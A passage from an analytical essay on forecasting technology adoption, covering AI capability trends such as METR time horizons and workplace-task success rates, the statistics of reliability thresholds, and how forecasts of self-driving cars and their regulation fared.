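The τ term comes from future shocks, which would accumulate even if the forecaster knew the true trend. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the trend from few data points, and it dominates at long range. With m = 5, the typical error is five times the one-year error at ten years ahead and nine times the one-year error at 20 years.

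The real errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond added one parameter to allow for this, the model matched the errors across nearly the whole 20-year range. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, though fewer technologies had records long enough to test.

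Farmer and Lafond's test is good evidence for trend models, and it includes cases where a trend broke. But it covers only technologies that were already improving. They dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Generating nuclear electricity requires a licence, and for decades expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. The test also concerned costs, so it is more relevant to the crossing date in a threshold model than to the number of users.

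Even a dependable trend leaves the date when a technology reaches a given threshold quite uncertain. Solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper a year, with a typical yearly shock of about 15%. Suppose some use becomes worthwhile when panels cost 37% of today's price, which the trend reaches in ten years. With the solar figures, Farmer and Lafond's full formula gives about a 15% chance that the price is that low in year 5, 50% in year 10 and 70% in year 15. In year 20 there is still about a one in five chance that it is too high.

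### A chatbot with a billion users

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, is the obvious AI counterpart to hybrid corn, since most people could start using it without waiting for a regulator. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in late 2023. According to Tech.eu, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman put the number above 800 million in October 2025. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, which may include people who use only its other products.

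Growth was smooth enough, but a forecaster still had to choose the right curve. Users multiplied by eight in the 23 months to October 2025. Another year of growth at the same percentage rate would have given about 2.4 billion users. A straight line through the same two points would have given just under 1.2 billion, almost exactly what OpenAI reported. The middle of an S-curve is close to a straight line, so growth may already have passed its fastest point, although three figures are too few to tell.

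The same problem arises for AI capabilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not fit S-curves to its results because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Countries differ as much as the corn districts did. Bengio and colleagues report that AI spread faster than the personal computer did, with more than half the population using it in some countries but probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A worldwide curve hides those differences, so a forecaster for one country would need to know where that country is on its own curve.

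### Does AI capability itself rise smoothly?

A threshold model depends on how capability improves. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this could happen. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at certain tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, success rates climb gradually on tasks of every length.

Mertens and colleagues started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers do in each occupation, and had an AI model pick out the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They wrote one or two realistic examples for each of 6,648 of these tasks, then collected answers from 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI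 had written them. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. After replacing 43% of the original data because of careless or implausible responses, they had 60,845 ratings.

Overall, 60% of the answers scored 7 or more. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks lasting from five minutes to 24 hours, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If progress continues at that pace, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound, since the growth in computing power behind recent progress may not last.

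The study found very little sign of crashing waves. A task ten times as long had a success rate only about 7 percentage points lower, and newer models improved by a similar amount on short and long tasks. The setup may have contributed to this result. Each example included all the information needed, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, so the study left out work that involves opening files, using software or going back and forth with colleagues.

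METR's software tests look much more like waves. METR has people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, and defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon rose from about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. By then METR had few tasks long enough to test such models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its enlarged set take a person eight hours or more, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

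METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This round included much longer tasks than earlier ones. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

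Time horizons have grown exponentially throughout, but the rate has changed. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that they grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since, or one doubling every 3.6 months. Someone who extended the older rate from GPT-4's 4 minutes in spring 2023 would have expected models to reach a working week around the start of 2029. Models reached it in 2026. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

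In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) had already argued for a different curve from METR's, even though METR's exponential explained 98% of the variation across the 15 leading models they used. A forecaster in early 2026 could reasonably have believed either curve. The November measurements favour the exponential for now.

The horizon figures are rough, but at the present pace a twofold error shifts a forecast by less than four months. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that the choice of tasks alone often leaves a factor of two of uncertainty in each direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, for example, cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven.

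Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

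The two studies disagree less about speed than they can seem to. By METR's measure, Mertens and colleagues' tasks show even faster progress, with the horizon doubling every 2.7 months. That is largely because success hardly depends on task length in their data, so a small rise in success greatly increases the length at which the success rate crosses 50% or 60%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate on a given task, which is the better measure for someone who wants to know when AI will be reliable enough for one particular job.

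The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise much faster on METR's tasks than in Mertens and colleagues' data. They multiply by about 1.5 each year in Mertens and colleagues' data, and by nearly 4 on METR's tasks when METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6 is combined with a doubling time of 3.6 months. A typical task would take about 11 years to go from 10% to 90% success at the first rate, and a little over three years at the second.

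### When a smooth rise looks sudden

Some jumps come from how researchers score tests. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues this in response to reports that language models suddenly gained abilities once they grew large enough. Many of the tests behind those reports gave credit only for a completely correct answer.

Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit number and gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all ten right is that probability raised to the tenth power.

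| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On arithmetic problems, a model's accuracy per digit could rise steadily for years while its score for whole answers stayed close to zero and then shot up. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many seemingly sudden gains in ability looked gradual when they gave partial credit or used enough test questions to measure small success rates.

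A forecaster who can measure the underlying steps may find steady progress behind a score of zero. But the jump is still real for the user, because a ten-digit number with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs the correct one. It therefore makes sense to extrapolate the trend in each step's accuracy, then use the result to calculate the chance that the whole job succeeds.

The Remote Labor Index is a pass-or-fail score of this kind. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients paid for, and the score is the share on which their work is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster who had extended the 2.5% by a few points a year would have forecast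 far too low a score. An agent must get many things right to pass a project, so the agents had probably been improving at the parts before the score rose.

A stricter standard can still produce a score of zero. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday tasks at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of its employees. By the same argument, that zero is weak evidence of how far the models are from meeting the standard.

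Averages over many tasks can also hide sudden changes in individual ones. METR lists six public tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 had not achieved a perfect score. Opus 4.5 failed every time on one that involved training a small chatbot, while its successor Opus 4.6, released within months, succeeded every time. Both models failed every time on another. METR also found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that wants to automate just one job may therefore see a sudden change while the average across all jobs rises gradually.

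Some work may follow a different trend. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. Fast progress on coding is therefore weak evidence of fast progress on tasks where success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

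### From three failures in ten to one in a thousand

On these trends, a use that tolerates mistakes can start early, but one that allows only one failure in a thousand could start much later. The forecaster calculates the start date the same way as the crossing date, but counts halvings of the failure rate instead of doublings of reliability.

The best models had reached a 30% failure rate by the third quarter of 2025. Getting from there to 1% takes 4.9 halvings, or about 11 to 14 years at 2.2 to 2.8 years each, so it would happen in roughly 2036 to 2039. Getting to 0.1% takes 8.2 halvings, or about 18 to 23 years, so it would happen in roughly 2043 to 2048.

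These dates depend heavily on the halving time staying fixed. Mertens and colleagues measured it around the middle of the curve, where success was roughly 60 to 70%. Their fitted curve assumes that the odds of success grow steadily, which shortens the halving time to about 1.7 years as success approaches 100%. The waits are then about 9 and 15 years. On METR's software tasks, the waits are much shorter, given the current doubling time and Opus 4.6's curve.

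| Failure rate to reach, starting from 30% | Workplace text tasks, fixed halving time | Workplace text tasks, steady growth in odds | Software tasks, steady growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5–4.4 years | 3.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 1% | 11–14 years | 9 years | 2.8 years |
| 0.1% | 18–23 years | 15 years | 4.5 years |

The text tasks suggest a wait of a decade or two for the strictest use, and the software tasks suggest less than five years. In every column, though, reaching 0.1% takes at least four times as long as reaching 10%. This gap between the tolerant and the strict use is more robust than either estimate of the wait.

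The Remote Labor Index is newer than the models Mertens and colleagues tested, and it shows faster progress. The best agent's failure rate fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in about 13 months, halving about every year and a half. At that pace, reaching a 1% failure rate would take almost nine more years. But the odds of success rose 27-fold over the same 13 months, and if they kept growing at that rate, it would take under two years. Both assumptions fit the past equally well but give very different answers at high reliability, and two measurements can't show which is right.

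METR's data are also weakest at high reliability. METR does not publish a 99% time horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at 99% to resemble those at 50% and 80%, which are very similar. But Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and only a little over an hour at 80%. Extending the same fitted curve to 99% gives a horizon of well under a minute.

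Much of that steep drop comes from occasional failures on very easy tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed everything that takes a person under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled. The curve may be flawed, or models may make a few mistakes however easy the task is. One of METR's alternative curves allows for such mistakes by multiplying every predicted success rate by 0.995, a figure loosely inspired by how often people slip up on trivial tasks. On that curve, the failure rate can never fall below 0.5%, however long the time horizon becomes. A use that allows at most one failure in a thousand would then need another remedy, such as a second system that checks the first.

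The failures in these studies are also much milder than those a regulator worries about. In Mertens and colleagues' data, a failure is an answer that a manager would want edited, and raters would presumably send back some good human work too. A model could produce unacceptable drafts fairly often and dangerous ones very rarely, and the two rates might fall at different speeds.

To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure. METR's standard evaluation has around 1,000 runs across all its tasks, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent. For uses that require the highest reliability, forecasters may have no observed trend to extend, and the first to collect enough evidence may be companies that already operate the system with a human in charge.

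## What did forecasters expect of self-driving cars, and what happened?

Between 2015 and 2019, academics, consultants, carmakers and amateur forecasters predicted when self-driving cars would launch and how their use would grow. Most of the predicted dates have now passed. The forecasters used very different methods, but nearly all got the launch date wrong. Their forecasts of growth after launch remain largely untested.

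### Growth curves with an assumed start year

The best-documented trend forecast is a Bass model in *Market Penetration Model for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lavasani, Jin and Du, 2016). Lavasani's dissertation from the same year, *Potential Implications of Automated Vehicle Technologies on Travel Behavior and System Modeling* (Sadat Lavasani Bozorg, 2016), gives the details. Nobody had sold a self-driving car yet, so Lavasani fitted Bass curves to American data on conventional cars, hybrid cars, internet use and mobile phones, and based the forecast on those curves.

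Lavasani took the coefficient of imitation, 0.34, from hybrid cars. Lavasani chose the coefficient of innovation (p), 0.001, by judgement, expecting Americans to try self-driving cars more readily than they had tried the first cars (p = 0.0002) but less readily than mobile phones (p = 0.0017). Lavasani set the market potential at 87 million cars, enough for three quarters of American households to have one each, because about that share used the internet.

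Lavasani also assumed that the curve starts in 2025. On that assumption, total sales reach 1.3 million cars by 2030, 8 million by 2035 and 36 million by 2040, and the market is saturated in 2059.

Lavasani tested how much the forecast depended on market potential and price. Raising the initial price premium from $10,000 to $30,000 delayed the curve by only about a year, which the dissertation attributes to a limitation of the Bass model. Lavasani did not test the start year, which matters much more. Moving it from 2025 to 2030 cuts the total for 2035 from 8 million cars to 1.3 million. The peak year for sales also depends on the borrowed p. The Bass formula puts the peak in about 2042 with Lavasani's choice, 2034 with the value for hybrids, and 2046 with the value for conventional cars.

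Juniper Research expected far more self-driving cars by 2025 than IHS Automotive did. In December 2015, Juniper forecast almost 20 million fully autonomous vehicles on the road by 2025, according to Automotive Fleet's *Study Forecasts Nearly 20M Self-Driving Cars by 2025* (2015). A year later, in *Taxi Sector to Lead Self-Driving Market to Over 22 Million Consumer Vehicles* (2016), it raised this to 22 million, with production rising from a few thousand in 2020 to 14.5 million in 2025. Fortune (2016) reported that IHS forecast nearly 600,000 sales worldwide in 2025, growing by 43% a year until 2035. Juniper's production figure for 2025 was about 24 times IHS's sales figure, though the two were published within six months of each other.

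In the Bass model, yearly sales grow fastest at the start, at a rate of about q − p, or about 42% a year with the average values from 213 applications. IHS was therefore forecasting that sales of self-driving cars would grow for ten years at about the fastest pace an average product reaches. Juniper's forecast of growth from a few thousand cars to 14.5 million in five years requires sales to multiply about fivefold every year.

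In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) quotes an estimate that Waymo had about 1,800 cars on the streets of five American cities in August 2025.

| Forecast for 2025 | Number of cars | Multiple of Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Juniper Research, on the road worldwide | 22 million | 12,000 |
| Fortune, IHS forecast of worldwide sales | 600,000 | 330 |
| Lavasani and colleagues, US sales in the first year (plain Bass formula) | about 100,000 | 56 |

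Chinese robotaxi companies give a little over half as many rides as American ones, so counting their cars might halve the first two multiples, but that would hardly help. Waymo's cars are also taxis, while all three forecasts were at least partly about cars people would buy. No company was selling private buyers a car that needed no driver at all.

Juniper thought the industry had already crossed the capability threshold, which left little to forecast except how fast factories could build the cars. Gareth Owen, who wrote the study, told Michell (2016), in *Self-driving cars to reach 14.5 million by 2025, says new study*, that the technology for totally driverless cars "exists today", though the cars would need extensive testing and roadside equipment to communicate with.

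Forecasters can avoid predicting a launch date by counting something that doesn't depend on it. Gartner (2019) forecast that the world would add 745,705 vehicles in 2023 with hardware that could enable driving without human supervision, up from 332,932 in 2019. Carmakers can fit cameras and computers years before anyone is allowed to use them without a driver, so a forecast like this could be exactly right even if there were no driverless trips.

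### RethinkX and the year 2021

The think tank RethinkX used a threshold model with a single fixed date. Its report, *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030* (Arbib and Seba, 2017), forecast that fleets of driverless electric taxis would provide 95% of US passenger miles within ten years of regulators approving driverless cars for widespread use. The report gave 2021 as the most likely year for approval, which it said depended on both the technology and the regulators.

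They argued that growth would be fast after approval because driverless taxis would cost less per mile than private cars. They calculated that in 2021 a new petrol car would cost 65 cents a mile, a paid-off one would cost 34 cents in fuel, insurance and maintenance, and a driverless taxi would cost 16 cents. The taxi would cost so little because it would be in use 40% of the time, compared with 4% for a private car, and would last 500,000 miles. Under pessimistic assumptions it would cost 24.5 cents, still less than the paid-off car.

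The headline forecast of 95% by 2030 assumes that approval comes in 2021 and that adoption reaches 95% of miles within ten years of approval, whenever it comes. Arbib and Seba call the 2021 date "a key variable" and say that adoption would unfold in the same way if approval came sooner. The alternatives they name alongside it are 2019 and 2020.

Arbib and Seba got the date wrong. Their model required Level 5 cars, which need no human in any conditions, and in January 2026 Brooks wrote that nobody yet claimed to have one. Their headline forecast for 2030 is also out of reach. Their timetable put 2026 in the middle of mainstream adoption, but *Where to next?*, McKinsey's survey of industry experts, puts American driverless rides at more than 450,000 a week. Assuming five miles a ride, that is about 0.003% of the 4 trillion passenger miles that Arbib and Seba started from.

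Nobody can score the conditional forecast yet, because Level 5 cars haven't been widely approved. The forecast isn't absurd, since a product following the average Bass curve takes 13 to 14 years to reach 95% of its market, and a very large saving might plausibly shorten that to ten.

Waymo's fleet in San Francisco is weak evidence against Arbib and Seba's ten-year forecast. They expected driverless taxis in the densest and most expensive cities to carry more passenger miles than private cars within about three years of approval. Waymo had an estimated 800 cars in the city in August 2025. If each did the work of ten private cars, as Arbib and Seba assumed, they would replace about 8,000, a small share of the city's cars. Arbib and Seba could fairly reply that Waymo's cars are Level 4, which drive themselves only in certain places and conditions, and that Waymo also pays people to help the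 cars remotely, an expense missing from their cost table. Anyone reusing the ten-year forecast with a later launch date should redo the cost estimate first.

### Executives, experts and crowds

Brooks also keeps a table of twenty predictions that senior executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none of them came true. Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts* lists similar predictions, including Audi's promise of a car that would really drive itself by 2020. It also lists an October 2017 prediction by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that fully autonomous cars would be on the road within four years. Huang assumed that lawmakers would have settled the main legal questions by then, but did not estimate how likely that was.

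In 2018, the accounting firm BDO averaged the industry's predictions of when driverless cars would arrive. The carmakers' average was about 2 a.m. on 11 June 2021, and the average for ride-hailing companies and suppliers was midnight on 14 March 2020 (*New study by BDO shows when driverless cars will arrive*, Robotics and Automation News, 2018).

All eighteen of the executives' predictions failed, but this is closer to one big miss than to eighteen, because the predictions were not independent. The executives were watching the same demonstrations and competing for the same investors, and whatever held back one company probably held back most of the others. If each prediction had had an independent one-in-five chance of coming true, all eighteen would have failed less than 2% of the time. Because the predictions were linked, their failure is stronger evidence about the industry's mood in 2017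 than about executives in general.

Forecast dates have slipped even in surveys of many experts, which might be expected to reduce the influence of salesmanship. The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed people in the industry every two years since 2021. Their dates in 2023 were two to three years later on average than in 2021, according to McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*. The next survey added another one to two years.

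| When experts expect it | 2023 survey | Next survey, two years later | Years away in 2023 | Years away two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis at large scale worldwide | 2029 | 2030 | 6 | 5 |
| Fully autonomous trucks become viable | 2031 | 2032 | 8 | 7 |
| Private cars that drive themselves in cities | 2030 | 2032 | 7 | 7 |

The one-year slip for robotaxis may be no more than rounding, since McKinsey's article on the 2023 survey gave 2030 for those too.

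Experts' predicted dates can slip even when their reasoning is sound. Someone who believes that a launch has a constant hazard of 0.2 per year expects to wait five years. If nothing has happened two years later, they still expect to wait five years, so their predicted date has moved by two. The warning sign is a date that slips by more than the time that has passed, as the average did between 2021 and 2023 if it slipped by closer to three years than two. Since then, robotaxis and trucks have come slightly closer, while self-driving private cars are as far away as ever. A published date shows none of this. A company that planned around the 2021 survey would have been wrong by several years, however well the experts had reasoned.

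In 2023, 52% of the experts expected the mass market for private cars to move to Level 3 or higher, where the system does all the driving while engaged. That share has since fallen to 39%, and the largest group now expects the market in 2035 to centre on systems that the driver must supervise.

A forecast by users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, now looks too early. In January 2017, Anthony (2017) asked them when fully autonomous cars would make up half of American new-car sales. By the time the question closed in 2020, 242 people had answered, and their combined estimate was December 2031. Americans buy roughly 16 million new cars a year, so the estimate implied sales of about 8 million autonomous cars a year by then. Lavasani's curve does not reach 8 million in total until 2035. McKinsey's experts now expect private cars that can drive themselves in cities to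 arrive in 2032, a year after the Metaculus users expected half of new American cars to be autonomous.

Forecasters did better on questions with short deadlines. From July 2017 to August 2018, the company Good Judgment ran a forecasting tournament with 17 questions about new car technology, eight of them about self-driving. Rahul Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde report in *Good Judgment "Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations" Challenge* that nearly 1,600 people made almost 12,000 forecasts, and that the crowd's final forecasts favored the wrong answer on only two of the 17 questions.

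The crowd leaned towards optimism at first on six of the eight self-driving questions and usually corrected itself. Through the end of 2017 it gave General Motors a 70% chance of testing an autonomous car in New York City before April 2018. By mid-January the figure was about 35%, and it kept falling towards zero. General Motors didn't run the test. In January the crowd was 90% sure that California would receive fewer than ten reports of accidents with autonomous cars in the first half of 2018. California received four in January alone and 26 over the six months.

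The crowd's one miss on self-driving was an underestimate. Forecasters were asked whether Waymo would open a driverless service to the public before July 2018. Their estimate started at about 75%, fell during the winter, and had stood at 15% for over a month when the question resolved yes in March. A forecaster who said 15% would get a Brier score of 0.72, against 0.06 for one who stayed at 75%. Most of the doubters cited general worries such as legal liability and public mistrust. The minority who expected a yes had noticed that Waymo already held a permit in Arizona, which met one of the two conditions for a launch.

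The question also resolved yes under lenient rules, which the organisers had published with it. A service limited to members of Waymo's Early Rider programme counted as open to the public, and an operator could be in the car as long as nobody sat in the driver's seat. With stricter wording, 15% might have been a good forecast.

### Brooks's own forecasts

On 1 January 2018, while most of the industry was promising driverless cars within a few years, Brooks published a list of forecasts with dates. Most took the form "no earlier than" a certain year, and he has reviewed them every January since.

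| Brooks's forecast of January 2018 | No earlier than | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| A lane on a public freeway for driverless cars only | 2021 | Not yet |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | San Francisco in 2023, if remote help is no bar |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Five cities in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within an area of a major US city | 2032 | San Francisco in 2024, if remote help is no bar |
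| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |

Brooks's record looks much better than the executives', partly because of the format of his forecasts. A "no earlier than" forecast is right if the event comes late or never comes, so someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" for everything would be right nearly every time. Brooks gave a latest date for only a few events. For example, he predicted that a major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now says this prediction is in grave danger. He also gave no probabilities, so the list can't be scored as a proper forecast. Most of his forecasts can fail only if the event comes early, which makes the 2032 forecast the most interesting one.

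At the start of 2024, that forecast looked likely to hold. Authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets after the cars caused traffic jams, got in the way of emergency crews and injured people. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) said the sceptics had been vindicated. General Motors had suspended its robotaxi company, Cruise, and closed it at the end of 2024. But in January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had described, eight years earlier than he predicted.

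Brooks doesn't fully count it, because people still help the cars. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he lists agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers who go out to shut doors passengers leave open. He argues that everyone in 2018 was promising cars that needed none of this help.

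Waymo's cars can be held up when remote help is slow, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out that day, but sometimes asked for a confirmation check first. So many asked at once that replies were delayed, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Waymo does not publish how often its cars need help on a normal day. Brooks says people believe it is every few miles, but that is hearsay.

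The reply is that remote staff who answer a car's question are not driving it. Nobody steers or brakes from a control room, and Brooks says that remote help is not the same as a driver taking back the wheel. His 2018 forecast does not mention remote staff. It requires arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major city, even in a restricted area, and in a note beside it he compares this with what Uber and ordinary taxis do. Readers who discussed his *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025) online complained that his standard was so vague that perhaps nothing Waymo did could meet it. Brooks's second reservation is that Waymo's cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. On his two dozen rides in 2025, the car rarely dropped him right at his house.

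In mid-2026 Brooks relaxed the rule for his 50-city forecast. Services with remote helpers now qualify, but those with a safety driver in a front seat still don't. Under the relaxed rule, the 2032 forecast was about eight years too late, and it is fairest to count it as a miss. If he had given it a 90% probability, his Brier score would have been 0.81.

Brooks's point about remote help is stronger as an argument about money. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him asking whether the economics of partial self-driving with remote supervision works at scale. Much of the appeal of a driverless taxi is saving a driver's pay, and every remote helper reduces that saving. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether Waymo and its smaller rival, Amazon's Zoox, make a profit. A forecaster can accept that Waymo has launched and still use that rate to judge how fast it will grow.

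The 50-city forecast looks safe even under the looser rule. Brooks declared it correct eighteen months early, because Waymo planned to go from five cities to ten in 2026 and would then have to reach 50 in a single year. Waymo has since added Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which were not among the five cities it had promised for 2026. If it also added those five, it would be in 13 cities and would need 37 more by the end of 2027 to prove him wrong.

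## Did the technology or the permit hold driverless cars back?

Forecasters who got the launch date of driverless cars wrong may have misjudged how soon the cars would drive well enough or how soon lawmakers would allow them. The difference matters for the next forecast, because anyone who blames the lawmakers will expect driverless cars to spread quickly once the laws change. Comparing American states allows a rough test, since they made very different laws about the same cars at about the same time.

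### Open states and closed states

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies in August 2015 to support the testing of self-driving cars on public roads. A second order in March 2018 set terms for cars with nobody inside, and companies had only to send the state a written statement that their cars met those terms. Texas passed a law in 2017 that allowed driverless cars without a state permit and stopped cities from adding their own rules. The state did not create an authorisation of its own until 2025. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run a car without a driver and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers in it.

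| Place | When the rules allowed cars with no driver | First driverless rides for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2018, with testing encouraged from 2015 | 2020 (Waymo, Phoenix) |
| Texas | 2017 | 2022 (Cruise, Austin), then 2024 (Waymo, Austin) |
| California | 2018 for tests and free rides, 2020 for paid rides | 2022 (San Francisco) |
| Germany | 2021, in approved areas | None by mid-2025 |
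| New York | Not yet | None |

The dates for Waymo come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund.

If permits had been the main constraint, Arizona and Texas should have had plenty of driverless taxis by about 2018. Texas got its first public service five years after passing its driverless-car law. No Texas law had stood in the way in 2015 either, when Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, sent a blind man through Austin alone in a prototype with no steering wheel. But that was one successful ride on a chosen route, and offering a regular service was much harder.

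Phoenix provides the best evidence on whether the cars were ready. Waymo took the operator out of the driver's seat in some of its cars there in 2017. But when it launched a commercial service in December 2018, most passengers rode with an operator behind the wheel, and Waymo did not offer the general public rides without one until October 2020. Arizona did not require those operators, so Waymo probably kept paying them because it did not think its cars were ready.

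We can infer roughly when a company thought its driverless cars were ready from its launch date if the law already allowed them. In places that don't yet allow them, their absence is almost no evidence about how well they work.

California has the most demanding permits of any state, but they did not keep driverless cars out. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Of these, 149.5 million (55%) were in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, 34% were in Phoenix and 8% were in Austin.

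This comparison isn't an experiment, though, because companies choose where to launch. California has rich, dense cities with mild weather, close to the companies' engineers, so it might have had even more driverless miles under Texan rules. San Francisco got its service two years after Phoenix, so a fair first guess is that the permits delayed it by at most two years. San Francisco's more difficult streets probably explain part of that gap. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have injury crashes 3.4 times as often per mile there as in Phoenix. Austin has a lower rate of these crashes than San Francisco and required no permit, yet Waymo arrived there two years after it arrived in San Francisco.

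The dates of the commission's decisions measure the delay more directly. Cruise applied for permission to charge for driverless rides in November 2021 and received it in June 2022. Waymo applied in December 2022 and received a decision in August 2023. Seven or eight months is a real delay, but it's short compared with the error in forecasts that missed by five years or more.

The comparison could also understate the effect of regulation, because regulators in a strict state can affect what companies do in a permissive one. When California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country within two days, although neither Texas nor Arizona had ordered it to. A company that fears losing its best market may operate more cautiously, or launch later, in places where it needs no permission.

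It is harder to tell whether the technology or the permit was the obstacle in New York and much of Europe. Germany's 2021 law allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas, but four years later the country still had no driverless taxi service open to the public, which seems similar to Texas. Britain passed its law in 2024 but planned to bring the full licensing system into force only in the second half of 2027, so until then the law is at least one of the obstacles. New York law still requires a hand on the wheel, and the cars might already be good enough to drive there. But Waymo notes that none of the cities in its safety comparison has appreciable snowfall, so its record doesn't show how the cars would perform in a New York winter.

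RethinkX's single approval date of 2021 therefore looks wrong. Arizona had in effect approved driverless cars three years earlier, but very little happened.

### Why nobody could prove the cars were safe beforehand

California's rules do not set a crash rate that driverless cars must achieve, so companies and officials have to decide what counts as good enough. One possible standard is the death rate of human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they met it.

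American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Call this rate *F*, so that *F* is 0.0000000109 per mile. A car with exactly that rate gets through any one mile without a death with probability 1 − *F*, and through *n* miles with probability (1 − *F*)ⁿ. Kalra and Paddock asked how large *n* must be before a car that is only as safe as a human would have no more than a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting (1 − *F*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

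n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / F ≈ 275 million miles

The approximation works because ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F* when *F* is tiny, and ln(0.05) is about −3. The same rule of three gives 3,000 attempts without a failure for a failure rate of one in a thousand. Human drivers would cause about three deaths on average over 275 million miles, and when the average is three, there are no deaths about one time in twenty.

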